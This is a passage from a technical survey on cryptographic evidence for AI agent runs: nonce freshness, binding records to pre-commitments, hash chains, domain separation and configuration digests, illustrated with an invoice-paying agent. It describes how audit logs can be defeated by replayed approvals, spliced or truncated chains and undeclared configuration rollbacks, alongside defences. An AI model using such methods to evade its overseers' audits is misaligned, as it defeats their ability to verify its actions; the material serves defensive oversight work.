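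If the verifier counts from the first use instead, it needs a longer margin. When the signer's clock runs a minute fast, the first use can come at 14:03 by the verifier's clock, 12 minutes before the age test starts to fail. Either way, the list stays short. With 10,000 runs spread evenly over a day, an 11-minute period keeps about 76 nonces on it at any time.

### Nonce stores in recent agent systems

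In ZeroGate, an approval service signs a short-lived pass that contains a nonce and covers one exact action, such as writing a particular file to a particular place. Before release, trusted software reconstructs the action from the data it is about to send, and the gate compares the reconstructed action with the pass. One transaction in a local SQLite database then consumes the nonce, updates any quota and stores a receipt. The database accepts each combination of issuer, workspace and nonce only once.

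In Wang's test, eight processes presented the same pass to one database, and the gate admitted one of them. Each fault scenario ran only once, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it fails.

The timings come from 4,800 successful writes to cloud storage. In the half where the client had obtained its passes in advance, the final step, from a worker picking up the action to the gate's permission, averaged 7.8 to 7.9 milliseconds with 1, 8 or 32 workers. This includes reconstructing the action, verifying the signature and writing to disk, so consuming the nonce takes only part of that time. All the gate calls came from one process and ran one at a time, so the figures don't show what happens when many verifiers compete for the lock.

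Passes obtained early are less fresh when they are used. With one worker, the average time from the start of preparation to the verified write rose from 53 milliseconds to 4.3 seconds, because each pass waited for the rest of its batch. This delay matters little for a pass that is valid for five minutes. For the invoice agent, however, a supplier's bank details can change during any gap between approval and payment.

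ZeroGate enforces single use only within one database. Two regional gates with separate databases can each accept a copy of the same pass, and restoring a database from an old backup makes nonces used since that backup available again. Wang also did not record the offset between the client's and the service's clocks, so the study has no measurements for deciding how much clock difference to allow.

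Khan's protocol governs the publication of data tables (agent integration is only planned). An independent notary signs a proof that the rows a job wrote are the rows it was meant to write. The proof names the target table and contains a nonce, which the commit step looks up in a ledger before making the table visible. The ledger must be durable, meaning it survives a crash, and linearizable, meaning simultaneous lookups behave as if they happened one after another.

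The reference program rejected a reused nonce in a hand-written test and in 400 machine-generated ones. On a batch of 200,000 rows, the commit step, which includes the nonce lookup, took about 7 milliseconds out of roughly 4 seconds. The fields Khan requires in a proof do not include an expiry time, so a ledger for such proofs can apparently drop a nonce only when the proof would fail for another reason, such as a retired key.

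Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement holds without revealing the private data behind it. Here the statement is that an agent's request satisfies a policy. The proof covers a fixed set of equations, called a circuit. The list of used nonces changes with every acceptance, so the gateway that receives the request checks freshness outside the circuit:

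`Accept(x, π) = VerifyAuth(pp, x, π) and Fresh(n, t, N)`

Here x is the public statement, π the proof and pp the system's public parameters. Fresh holds exactly when the nonce n is not in the set N of used nonces and the time t lies between two bounds set by the gateway. After accepting a request, the gateway adds n to N. The implementer has to make the lookup and the addition a single operation, because the formulas don't specify this.

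The nonce n and the timestamp t must both be part of x so that the proof covers them. If the proof did not cover the nonce, an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof, and the list of used nonces would not show a repeat. Fresh checks that a nonce is unused but not that the gateway issued it, so the formula calculates a request's age from t alone.

On a desktop processor, generating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average over 20 runs, and verifying it took 309. Both figures include starting a new Node.js process each time. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández did not time the freshness check. It would probably add little time, since ZeroGate did its whole check in under 8 milliseconds, though on other hardware.

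### Live checks and later audits

A live verifier decides whether run 42 may start, so it checks whether the pre-commitment is recent. An auditor who opens the file a year later cannot use that test, because every pre-commitment in the archive is too old to pass. The auditor instead checks whether the operator signed the pre-commitment before the run, and how long before.

The auditor needs outside evidence of the earliest and latest possible signing times, because the operator wrote the signing time in the pre-commitment. A nonce gives the earliest time, since nobody could have signed it before it existed, but the auditor relies on the verifier's record of when it sent the challenge. A public random value removes the need for that record. Some services publish a new unpredictable value every minute or so, and anyone can look up later when a given value appeared. Because everyone can use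 the same value, it doesn't enforce single use.

A timestamping service or log establishes the latest possible signing time by registering a digest of the signed pre-commitment, which must have existed by then. As long as the service or log is honest, the operator can only widen the interval of possible signing times, by using an old random value or registering late. The operator cannot make a pre-commitment look more recent than it is, or make one signed after the run look earlier.

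Write E for the earliest signing time, L for the latest and S for the start of the run. Then

`S − L ≤ age of the pre-commitment at the start ≤ S − E`

Suppose that for run 42 the verifier sent the challenge at 14:04:00, an outside log recorded the pre-commitment at 14:04:30, and the run started at 14:05:00. The table compares this timeline with four variants.

| Case | Earliest signing time | Latest signing time | Start of the run | Age at the start | What the auditor can conclude |
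| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 42 as it happened | 14:04:00 | 14:04:30 | 14:05:00 | 30 to 60 seconds | Signed before the run and within the limit |
| No log entry | 14:04:00 | Unknown | 14:05:00 | At most 60 seconds | Not stale, but possibly signed after the run |
| No challenge | Unknown | 14:04:30 | 14:05:00 | At least 30 seconds | Signed before the run, but possibly stale |
| Stale pre-commitment | 09:00:00 | 09:00:30 | 14:05:00 | 304.5 to 305 minutes | Too old |
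| Run 41's record substituted | 14:04:00 | 14:04:30 | 14:00:00 | −4.5 to −4 minutes | Signed after this run began |

Without the log entry, the operator could have watched run 42 fail and then signed a "pre-commitment" at 14:09 with terms chosen to fit the result. The 14:04 challenge would still match. A live verifier that received the pre-commitment before 14:05 can rule this out, but an auditor has to trust that verifier's account.

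The start time also needs independent support, because it comes from the operator's run record. If the payment provider's records show the payment at 14:06, the auditor knows that at least this step came after the log entry.

An audit also changes how long a verifier must keep used nonces. The 11-minute period works only when the verifier compares the signing time with its own clock. An auditor compares two past times, and the gap between them is the same no matter when someone submits the evidence. If operators can submit evidence years later, the record of used pre-commitments must last as long.

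### Restarts, offline devices and lost stores

A verifier that accepts each nonce only once will reject run 42's restart at 14:07. The operator can request a new challenge and sign a new pre-commitment for each attempt, which takes one exchange of messages and leaves evidence of both attempts. Alternatively, the verifier can store the run number with the nonce and let run 42 reuse it, provided that a second attempt cannot pay the invoice again.

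Wang tested a crash of this kind by killing the process after the gate had consumed the nonce but before the request went out. The gate refused to admit the pass again. The test program then sent the saved original request under the admission already on record, and the write succeeded. This was safe because the storage service creates a file only if the file does not yet exist. The service also checks the pass's expiry, so recovery had to finish within the original five minutes. Wang does not claim the same safety for payments. After the crash at 14:06, the invoice agent would first have to check with the payment provider whether the payment had gone through.

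An offline device cannot receive a challenge when it needs one. A verifier can give it a batch of nonces in advance, but a nonce issued on Monday only shows that the signature dates from Monday or later. A clock is more useful while it keeps running. One that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would take almost a year to be wrong by 10 minutes. The bigger risk is a power failure that resets the clock to a default date. The device's new pre-commitments may then look years old, which would lead the verifier to reject them all.

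An offline verifier cannot check whether someone has withdrawn an approval. According to Wang, it can accept the risk of stale approvals, reject everything while disconnected, or rely on a separate guarantee that nothing will change for a set time. Reuse across verifiers, as with the auditor and the insurer, is easier to prevent. If each pre-commitment names the one verifier that may accept it, the verifiers don't need to share a list.

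If the invoice verifier loses its list of used nonces and restarts with an empty one at 14:05, run 41's pre-commitment passes, because it is only 7 minutes old and its nonce is no longer listed. The safe response is to reject everything with a signing time earlier than 14:05 plus the clock allowance. This also rejects run 42's honest pre-commitment from 14:04, so the operator has to sign another and start a little late. Restoring the list from a backup does not avoid the problem, because the backup lacks every nonce used since it was made.

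Rejecting honest evidence does more harm after a run than before it. Before a run, the operator can usually sign again within seconds. Afterwards, the payment has gone out and nobody can sign a pre-commitment for it, so the record stays defective even though the agent did nothing wrong. This favours strict limits before a run and a careful look at the cause when evidence arrives afterwards.

A verifier that has lost its list of used nonces can't determine whether a nonce has been used, so it should not report a replay. Krausz requires a separate reason code, `instrument_failure`, when a check could not finish because the verifier's own equipment failed. This code keeps a database outage from being counted as a series of attacks.

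## Tests that tie a record to its run

Freshness tests check the pre-commitment but do not show that the run record filed with it describes the same run. An age test with a lower limit rejects run 41's record when it is filed for run 42, but it accepts the record of an easier run 43 that starts at 14:06, 2 minutes after the operator signed run 42's pre-commitment. To detect this swap, the verifier needs a signed link between the record and its run.

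### Building the link

The operator creates the link by including a few extra values in the bytes it signs. For run 42, the statements could look like this:

```
pre-commitment
    type             "pre-commitment/1"
    run              42
    nonce            the verifier's 14:04 challenge
    configuration    digest of A
    task             pay invoice
    signing time     14:04

c = SHA-256(pre-commitment)

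entry i of the run record
    type             "run-entry/1"
    run              42
    pre-commitment   c
    position         i
    previous         c if i = 0, otherwise SHA-256(entry i - 1)
    event            what happened at this step
```

The run record is a chain of entries, one for each step, and the operator signs the pre-commitment and every entry. The hashes cover the content but not the signature. Msebenzi also requires this, so that re-encoding a signature does not break the chain.

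The operator signs the pre-commitment before the record's contents are known, so the pre-commitment fixes the run number and the nonce instead of a hash of the record. An entry, which the operator signs later, can include the hash of the pre-commitment.

The verifier then works through five steps:

1. It looks up the number of the run it is asking about, and the challenge it sent for that run, in its own files.
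2. It checks the signatures and the types.
3. It compares the run number and nonce in the pre-commitment with the values from its files.
4. It hashes the pre-commitment, and compares the result and the run number with the values in every entry.
5. It checks that the positions count up from 0 without a gap and that each entry contains the hash of the one before.

The table shows how the comparisons come out when someone presents different combinations of statements for run 42.

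| Evidence presented for run 42 | Run number in pre-commitment | Challenge | Run number in record | Pre-commitment hash in record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both statements from run 42 | Matches | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Record from run 41 | Matches | Matches | Differs | Differs |
| Pre-commitment from run 41, swapped in after the run | Differs | Differs | Matches | Differs |
| Pre-commitment from run 41, used to start run 42 | Differs | Differs | Matches | Matches |
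| Both statements from run 41 | Differs | Differs | Differs | Matches |

If an attacker gives run 41's pre-commitment to the agent's software before run 42 starts, the software puts that pre-commitment's hash into run 42's record. The hash in the record then matches the pre-commitment, and only the pre-commitment's run number and challenge are wrong.

When both statements come from run 41, their run numbers also match. A verifier that took the expected number from the evidence would therefore accept them, even if it were checking run 42. It has to get the number 42 from another source, such as its list of challenges or the relying party's payment order.

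An attacker might try to relabel run 41's record as run 42's by changing the run number and replacing the pre-commitment hash. The signature covers both values, so it no longer verifies after the change, and making a new one requires the operator's private key.

Published designs contain parts of this construction. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that a server sign a first entry before an agent session begins. This entry fixes the session's identity, its start time and the actions the log must include, and its hash becomes the root of the chain. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), on auditing agents that use tools, computes one digest over a claim, the evidence for it and the execution that produced it, so moving a receipt to another claim or execution changes the verifier's inputs. The "output-binding" in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness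 Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) links a record to the machine that produced it.

### What weaker links miss

Anyone who can write to the archive can change a run number in a file name, database column or unsigned label from 41 to 42 without invalidating the record's signature. The verifier can use that number to find the record, but must then check that the number inside the signed bytes matches the expected run number.

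A chain that always starts from the same value has a related weakness. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that work in loops, starts its log from a string of zeros. Each link is a keyed hash of the position, the entry and the previous link, so nobody without the key can alter an entry unnoticed. However, if two runs use the same key and their entries do not contain a run number, a verifier would accept the first entry of one run as the first entry of the other, and would also accept one whole chain in place of the other.

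Msebenzi avoids a constant starting value by hashing the format version, the session identifier and the word "genesis". The three values must be separate fields of a JSON object. If a program joined them into one string, version `x/0` with session `123` and version `x/01` with session `23` would both give `x/0123`. A chain from one session would then have a valid starting value for the other. Starting from the hash of the pre-commitment ties the chain to the agreed terms as well as to the run. If the operator signed two different pre-commitments for run 42, the chain's starting value would match only one of them.

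The link must also work in both directions. If only the pre-commitment contains a run number, any record of an invoice payment fits it. If the record contains the pre-commitment's hash but the pre-commitment has no run number or challenge, one pre-commitment can serve several runs. Someone could then repeat a failed run until it passed and file the last record, which would contain the correct hash.

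Msebenzi's format also links the record to the authorising check by requiring both to contain the same hash of the requested action. The hash covers what identifies the action, such as the tool and its arguments, but not the time or outcome. This lets a verifier confirm that the agent did what someone approved. However, if runs 41 and 42 call the same tool with the same arguments, they produce the same hash, so the hash cannot distinguish between the two requests.

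### Types and lengths in the signed bytes

The invoice operator signs pre-commitments and entries with the same key. Suppose both had the same fields and no type label, and `check: passed` was a requirement in a pre-commitment but an outcome in an entry. Someone could then file the pre-commitment as the record, and the relying party would mistake the requirement for the result.

The usual defence is domain separation, which adds a different fixed label to the signed or hashed bytes for each purpose. A signature made for one purpose then does not verify for another, even if the rest of the bytes are the same. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising the actions of local agents, signs its receipts under the label `catp:receipt-signature:v2`. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) uses one label for hashing journal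 records, another for signing them, and a third for a witness's signature on the state of the log.

Merkle trees need the same protection. An internal node is the hash of two digests, which together are 64 bytes with SHA-256. If the tree doesn't label leaves and internal nodes differently, someone could present those 64 bytes as a log entry, and the inclusion proof would verify even though nobody had logged them. Alshammari and Bahsi put a zero byte before every leaf and a one byte before every internal node before hashing, so the two cannot be confused.

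Saidi (2026), in *MutMem V2*, a protocol for checking the history of an agent's memory, combines labels with explicit lengths. It computes the hash of each object as follows, where D is a fixed label for this kind of hash and each length takes up four bytes:

`SHA-256(D || length || kind || length || schema || length || body)`

The lengths remove the ambiguity in `x/0123`. One reading has lengths 3 and 3 and the other 4 and 2, so the hashed bytes differ.

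### Spliced entries and shortened chains

Suppose run 42's record has four entries: the start, the payment, the failed check and the close. Someone replaces the failed check with the passed check from the same position in run 41. The substituted entry has a valid signature and the right position, but its run number, pre-commitment hash and link to the payment entry are wrong. The closing entry's link to the entry before it no longer matches either. A verifier can reject the record on any one of these mismatches.

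Msebenzi's records include a session identifier, a position and a link to the previous record, all inside the signed bytes, so a single record moved into another chain also fails verification. Msebenzi states that the chain does not protect against replay of a whole chain. Preventing this requires an expected run number or a challenge from outside the file.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, points out that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Someone can therefore drop the failed check and the closing entry from the end of run 42's record, and the start and the payment will still verify.

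In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe software that runs an agent in a loop, has a separate check decide whether each step is done, and writes every decision to a ledger. They prove that the ledger's plain hash chain reveals a change to any row except the last, provided that the attacker cannot recompute the rows after the changed one. The last row is unprotected because no later row holds its hash, yet it contains the final verdict, which an attacker would most want to change. The chain uses no secret, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can also produce a new chain that verifies. Signing the entries prevents such a rewrite by anyone without the key, but it does not prevent someone from dropping the last entries.

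A closing entry that contains the number of entries helps detect removed records if the verifier requires that entry. The conference proposal has the server sign the last link when the session closes. Msebenzi's optional checkpoint also fixes the length, but the verifier only has to check it if it is present. Someone who removes the last three records can remove the checkpoint too, and the verifier will still return "valid".

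A missing closing entry doesn't prove tampering, because the server may have crashed before writing it. The verifier in *Bounded Loops* reports a partly written last row separately from an edited one. But a crash between rows leaves the same file as deliberately deleting the rows that followed.

To check that a log is complete, the verifier needs the hash of the last entry, or the number of entries, from a place the attacker cannot change. *BioFirewall*'s verifier accepts both as inputs, although in the current release one administrator controls both the log and the verifier. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a design for confining coding agents, a broker carries out operations for the agent and returns the hash and signature of each log record as a receipt, which a later reader can compare with the log. The broker also writes an authorisation record before each operation and a final record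 after it, so dropping only the final record leaves an authorisation without a result.

How much an attacker can remove depends on how often somebody stores the latest hash elsewhere. If the log gains an entry every two seconds and the hash is copied out every minute, about 30 entries can be unprotected at a time. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which covers robots controlled by language models, suggests storing a copy after every privileged action in high-risk uses, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. For the invoice agent, it would make sense to store a copy right after the payment and another after the check.

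A later signed message can also fix the end of a chain. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, proposes that in a future version, the signature on an agent's message would cover the hash of the latest record in its run. If the message relies on an earlier tool call, the recipient could ask for every record from that call up to the message. Nobody could then leave out a record that contradicts the message's claim, such as a later edit to a file that had passed its tests.

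*Bounded Loops* reports separately whether the rows link correctly, whether the last hash matches a copy from elsewhere, and whether the ledger includes every attempt in the receipt. The program signals failure when a check fails or cannot run. Deleting old rows to save space would look like an attack, so the operator has to keep or delete whole runs.

### Valid evidence in the wrong place

Alshammari and Bahsi tested how a verifier treats genuine evidence from the wrong context. Their prototype handles messages between agents of different organisations. They used an invented healthcare workflow with four events: a general practitioner's agent refers a patient, a consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, the laboratory's agent returns the result, and a claim goes to the insurer.

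Each message has its own evidence bundle, which contains the sender's signature, a proof that the message is in a log, and a signed checkpoint that fixes the log's state at one point. The bundle can also contain a witness's signature on the checkpoint, a proof that the log only grew since the previous checkpoint, and a chain of capabilities, which are signed permissions to act for someone else. The verifier works offline from these files and keys it already has. When the message is a claim, the verifier also checks the bundle of the MRI result that the claim relies on.

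The verifier always checks the sender's signature, the log proof and the checkpoint. Four more checks, which depend on settings, cover the witness, the growth of the log, the capabilities, and a journal of witnessed checkpoints. The study compared a profile that had all four switched on to four profiles that each had one switched off. A setting left blank counts as off, so an administrator who forgets one gets a weaker verifier.

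Alshammari and Bahsi generated 300 synthetic cases, which gave 1,200 valid bundles. In the main timing test, the verifier accepted all 300 claims under each of the five profiles, in three rounds. With every check on, the median time for a claim was 930 milliseconds. Switching off the journal check reduced this to 352 milliseconds, because the verifier no longer had to read the whole journal twice and verify two signatures for each of its 1,200 records. The other three settings made no clear difference.

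They then made 17 defective cases. In most of these, they changed or removed something:

- the message, or the sender's signature on it
- a digest or a position in the log proof
- the root of a checkpoint, or the signature on the previous one
- the proof that the log only grew, in two ways
- the scope of a capability, or the message it applied to
- the witness's signature, altered in one case and missing in another
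- the earlier result, or the journal file
- an unsigned label on the earlier result for the action, the case or the examination.

The verifier rejected all 17 with every check on. In the cases with changed labels, it rejected a genuine result because someone had changed its unsigned label to a wrong value, so it was evidently reading the label. These cases don't show what it would do if someone gave the wrong result the right label.

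The next experiment resembles the substitution of run 41's record for run 42's. Alshammari and Bahsi left the evidence unchanged and put it where it did not belong. They tried five kinds of swap, each in ten contexts and under all five profiles, or 250 attempts:

| Valid evidence put in the wrong place | Rejected | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result from another case | 50 | 0 |
| Result from the same case, but another examination | 50 | 0 |
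| Capabilities for another message | 40 | 10 |
| Witness signature for another checkpoint | 50 | 0 |
| Log proof and checkpoint for another message | 50 | 0 |

All ten acceptances came from the profile without the capability check. Alshammari and Bahsi had predicted them because that profile does not read the capabilities. Omitting the check saved no time (a median of 931 milliseconds against 930). The swapped log proofs failed an earlier comparison with the message, so their row does not show how the verifier would handle a transplanted proof on its own.

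An exploratory test found a fault in the verifier. The signed claim referred to result A by an identifier, which the verifier used to look up a file. Alshammari and Bahsi put result B where the verifier would look for A. B was a genuine result for the same case and examination, but from later in the sequence. The verifier accepted B in all 50 attempts, including the ten with every check on. In a follow-up that substituted an earlier result, it again accepted all 50.

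The verifier had checked that B was valid and of the right type, and that the case and examination matched, but not that B was the result the claim referred to. The claim's signature covered the identifier but not the content stored under it, so whoever controlled the files could change which result the identifier pointed to. Only the offline verifier, which a later auditor would use, lacked this check. The program that issued claims required the particular result in its own workflow state.

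Alshammari and Bahsi corrected this by adding a signed reference to the content of the earlier evidence. The reference contains the hash of the earlier message, the sender's key, the message's position in the log, and the identity of the checkpoint. The verifier compares it with the evidence it has loaded, under every profile. They tested the new version against one that lacked this comparison but already read the case and examination from signed fields:

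| Evidence loaded for the claim | Without the signed reference check | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct result | 350 accepted | 350 accepted |
| An earlier valid result for the same case and examination | 50 accepted | 50 rejected |
| A later valid result for the same case and examination | 50 accepted | 50 rejected |
| The same message, logged at another position | 50 accepted | 50 rejected |
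| Another valid result with changed unsigned labels | 50 accepted | 50 rejected |
| The correct result, found under another identifier | 50 accepted | 50 accepted |
| The correct result, for a claim without the new reference | 50 accepted | 50 rejected |

A message hash alone is not enough when the same message appears at another position in the log, because both copies have the same hash and only their positions distinguish them. Two of the invoice agent's entries with the same event would also be indistinguishable if they contained neither a run number nor a position.

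The corrected version also rejects old claims that lack the reference, even when the result is right. This is inconvenient for anyone with an archive of them, but if the verifier accepted such claims, an attacker could still pair one with the wrong result.

In further tests, the new version rejected all 120 attempts with malformed references or identifiers. Another 500 attempts repeated ten older kinds of fault under the five profiles. The verifier accepted 40 of these, each of which lacked evidence that the active profile did not require.

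These counts don't give an error rate for real systems. The 50 attempts in each row reuse ten contexts under five profiles, the data are synthetic, and nobody searched for combinations of faults. The log and the witness also ran under the same administration. The study does show that a verifier can reject 17 out of 17 defective bundles and still accept the wrong record every time, a fault that a test suite that only damages evidence would not have found.

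### Expected values from outside the bundle

A bundle often includes a manifest, which lists its files and their hashes. Checking the files against the manifest detects damage in transit, but not substitution by an attacker who can also change the manifest. Such an attacker can put run 41's record in run 42's bundle and update the hash to match. Signing the manifest prevents that update, but the attacker can still present run 41's entire bundle with its own signed manifest.

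*Bounded Loops* calls a check self-attested if the thing being checked controls the value that the check reads. In one example, the project's own ledger recorded which check had made each decision. The program got that name from the check itself, so a check could have supplied a false one. The hash chain would then have protected the false name from later changes.

*Axient* (Nechepurenko, 2026) addresses the same problem for financial systems that combine web services with a blockchain. For each tested scenario, the system keeps evidence from seven layers, including the contract's state on the blockchain, the service's data, and what the browser showed. Every piece of evidence contains the hash of a manifest that fixes the code, addresses and roles in use. It also contains an identifier computed from the scenario, the manifest, the role and the command.

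Nechepurenko defines a splice as a package that presents evidence from different runs, manifests or scenarios as one coherent whole. To rule it out, the verifier applies three conditions:

- Every required record and every link between records leads to the same declared set of runs.
- Each scenario identifier occurs exactly once.
- Every layer can be traced from that set's manifest and ledger.

Nechepurenko proves that a layer from elsewhere then fails, unless the attacker also forges one of the identities the verifier checks. The proof assumes that the verifier checks all of them and has a trusted, fixed commitment to the set. This commitment must be independent of the package under examination, because otherwise an attacker could replace every file along with its checksum and the result would still be consistent. For run 42, the auditor could meet this condition by storing the hash of the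 closing entry when the run ends, but not by taking the hash from the bundle a year later.

The practical evidence for *Axient* is narrower than the proof. The published result covers 12 scenarios with seven layers each, or 84 pieces of evidence. Two separate builds produced identical file lists, and a second program accepted the finished archive. These results show the checks accept a good package, but Nechepurenko gives no count of attempted splices. The public archive also leaves out the raw data, so an outsider cannot recompute most of the hashes.

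Agreement between the layers may also be weak evidence that the system ran. If a program copied one expected value into all seven layers, the hashes would match even if the system had never run. Likewise, two copies of the invoice agent's run number confirm each other only if they come from different places.

When a format repeats a value in several objects, the verifier has to compare every copy. *CATP*'s receipt repeats fields from a log entry, and the verifier must check that each one matches the entry. The receipt can have a valid signature even if its values differ from those in the log.

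Saidi applies this approach to larger bundles. When an agent retrieves items from its memory, the bundle contains 13 objects about the request and five about each item, so a request that returns three items needs 28. The verifier first checks that every object is present exactly once and that the five objects for an item share one identifier. It then compares values across objects in five areas:

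- the identities and permissions of the parties
- the request and its receipt
- the decisions about what to return
- the content and history of each item
- the final receipt.

If an attacker attaches the history of one memory to the content of another, the comparison for that item fails, even if both are genuine. Leaving an item out changes the number of objects and the final receipt. The verifier must get the fingerprint of the trusted master key from outside the bundle. Saidi calls accepting a fingerprint supplied inside the bundle "circular trust".

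Two verifiers for *MutMem V2*, one in JavaScript and one in Python, gave the expected answer and the expected main reason in all 72 test cases. In a separate set based on the production system, the results agreed in all 42 cases. These tests check whether programs follow the specification. If the specification lacked a comparison, as the original reference in Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype did, two programs that followed it correctly would both accept the wrong evidence.

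## Tests for a changed configuration

The run number and the pre-commitment hash show that a record belongs to run 42, but not which configuration the agent ran. After the undeclared change from configuration A to B, the record is still recent and belongs to the right run, so it passes the freshness and binding tests. To catch the change, the verifier needs a digest that differs whenever the agent's behaviour could differ, and otherwise stays the same.

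### What a configuration digest covers

Six components determine how an agent behaves. A component's name or version number is a poor substitute for its hash, because someone can change the component and keep the label.

| Component | What to hash | A change that a label alone would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The weights, or the exact version if only the provider has the weights | New weights under the old name |
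| System prompt | The full text | One added sentence |
| Tools | Code, description and permissions | New code under the old version number |
| Policy | The rules in force | A higher payment limit |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, cutoffs, penalties, output limit | A default inherited from the machine |
| Runtime code | The agent software and its libraries | A different rule for retries |

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that contain a hash of an agent's complete set of tools. For an open-source tool, the hash covers the source code, so it changes if an attacker installs different code under the same name and version. For a closed tool, it covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. Zhou leaves out conversation history and stored memories because they change with every interaction. They also influence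 what the agent does, so two runs with the same hash can still behave differently. The run record should contain separate hashes of the history and memories.

Canonical encoding prevents differences in the digest that have nothing to do with behaviour. Nelson requires programs to sort fields by name at every level, remove unnecessary spaces, write each number in its shortest exact form, and use one standard form for accented characters. A temperature written as 0.70 on one machine and 0.7 on another then gives the same digest. These rules preserve list order, whereas Zhou's program sorts the tools before hashing them. Sorting avoids a false alarm when two servers list the same tools in different orders. However, if the agent software copies the tool descriptions into the prompt in list order, that order can affect which tool the model picks, and sorting would hide a real difference.

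Comparing digests can give the wrong result when configuration files omit values. A file that omits the temperature and a file that sets it to the default describe the same behaviour but have different digests. If two machines have different defaults and both files omit the temperature, the digests match although the behaviour differs. Alimoğlu's experiment, in which a program inherited settings from its machine, shows that this happens in practice. The program should therefore fill in every default before it computes the digest. If the prompt includes today's date, the program should hash the prompt as a template and record the date separately, so that the digest doesn't change every day.

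A single digest reveals that something changed but not what. Hashing each component first, and then the six results in a fixed order, solves this:

`configuration digest = SHA-256(model || prompt || tools || policy || sampling || runtime)`

Each part is a 32-byte SHA-256 digest, so the verifier knows where one ends and the next begins. If the statements include the six parts as well as the total, the verifier can report that only the policy differs.

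### Committed, observed and approved

The verifier compares the committed, observed and approved configurations. The committed configuration comes from the pre-commitment. The observed configuration must come from a new measurement taken during the run, not from a copy of the digest in the pre-commitment. The approved configuration comes from a list kept by whoever has authority over the agent, such as the company's finance department.

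Suppose the company has approved configuration A and has never approved B. It withdrew its approval of Z last month because Z did not check for duplicate invoices. In some of the cases below, the company replaces A with a stricter configuration, D, at 14:04:30, half a minute before run 42 starts.

| Case | Committed | Observed | Approved at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary run | A | A | A |
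| Unapproved change after signing | A | B | A |
| Rollback after signing | A | Z | A |
| Rollback before signing | Z | Z | A |
| Outdated pre-commitment | A | A | D |
| Approved update after signing | A | D | D |
| No two values agree | A | B | D |

A verifier that compares only two of the three values misses some mismatches. If it compares the committed and observed values, it accepts both the rollback before signing and the outdated pre-commitment. If it compares the observed and approved values, it accepts a run under D even though the operator committed to A. Only the committed and approved values exist before the run, so a check at that point cannot detect a later change.

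A rollback is easy to miss because the old configuration has a genuine approval. An attacker who knows that Z pays duplicate invoices can reinstall it and replay last month's signed approval. The verifier needs to know the period during which each approval applied. Numbering the approvals also helps, because a verifier that has seen approval 8 can refuse approval 7. A rollback can be the right decision, such as when A turns out to have a worse fault than Z. In that case the company should issue approval 9 for Z rather than reuse the old approval.

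The outdated pre-commitment is 1 minute old when the run starts, so it passes the 10-minute age limit. The operator signed it at 14:04, when A was still approved, and the agent did what the operator had committed to. The rollback before signing produces the same pattern, in which two values match and the approved value differs. A verifier can distinguish the two cases by the signing time, because in the rollback the company had withdrawn Z long before the operator signed.

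Nelson's draft makes a similar comparison for the permissions of the user who authorises the agent. The receipt can include a digest of the user's roles and entitlements at signing, which the verifier compares with the current ones. If they differ, the verifier by default permits the action and signals that the user should authorise the agent again. A stricter setting blocks the action, which seems the better choice for a payment agent whose approver has just lost signing authority.

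An auditor must compare a run with the configuration that was approved when the run started. Comparing year-old runs with today's approved configuration would make nearly every honest record in the archive look wrong.

### Change notices

A signed change notice lets the verifier separate a declared change from an undeclared one. Suppose the operator replaces a faulty invoice-matching tool during run 42, after the payment and before the check. The new tool turns configuration A into a configuration here called E. The notice could look like this, where `c` is the hash of run 42's pre-commitment:

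```
change notice
    type              "configuration-change/1"
    run               42
    pre-commitment    c
    notice number     1
    from              digest of A
    to                digest of E
    component         invoice-matching tool
    reason            misreads dates on some invoices
    takes effect      after entry 2
    approval          hash of the approval of E
    signing time      14:06
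```

The run number and pre-commitment hash prevent anyone from reusing the notice for another run. The two digests limit the notice to one change, so a notice for E does not cover a switch to B. If there are several changes, each notice after the first must start from the configuration in which the previous one ended.

A notice does not approve the new configuration. An operator could declare a switch to B, and the run would still break the rules if the company never approved B. An automatic installer could also switch the agent to an approved configuration without any notice. The verifier should therefore report separately whether the change was declared and whether the configuration was approved. It also helps if the person who approves changes holds a key that the agent's runtime cannot use, because otherwise an attacker who controls the runtime can request a notice for their own change.

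The notice has to precede the switch. If the operator could sign it afterwards, anyone caught making a change could write an excuse. The chain of entries can establish the order without a clock, provided that the agent's software measures the configuration once more after receiving the notice:

| Position | Event | Measured configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Start of the run | A |
| 1 | Payment | A |
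| 2 | Notice received, with its hash | A |
| 3 | New tool installed | E |
| 4 | Check against the invoice, failed | E |
| 5 | Close | E |

Entry 2 contains the notice's hash, so the notice existed before that entry, and the measurement in the same entry shows that A was still running. Without entry 2, the verifier would know only that the switch happened sometime between the payment and entry 3. Emergency repairs will sometimes happen before anyone signs a notice. A late notice can explain such a change, but the verifier should not treat it as equivalent to one signed before the change.

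The switch splits the record into entries 0 to 2, which belong to A, and entries 3 to 5, which belong to E. The verifier repeats the three-way comparison for each segment. The split also affects what the relying party can learn from the outcome, because the agent paid under A but a tool that belongs to E judged the payment. Counting the failed check simply as a failure of E would therefore be wrong.

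The verifier can establish more when the software measures the configuration more often. If it measures A at the start and E at the close, with nothing in between, the verifier cannot tell which configuration made the payment. If somebody switches from A to B and back between two measurements, the record shows only A. Measuring immediately before each important action shortens this gap, but the configuration can still change between the measurement and the action.

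### Nelson's distinction between updates and substitution

Nelson's model commitment combines five values, and the verifier recomputes it immediately before the agent acts:

`SHA-256(model name || model version || prompt hash || runtime configuration hash || receipt hash)`

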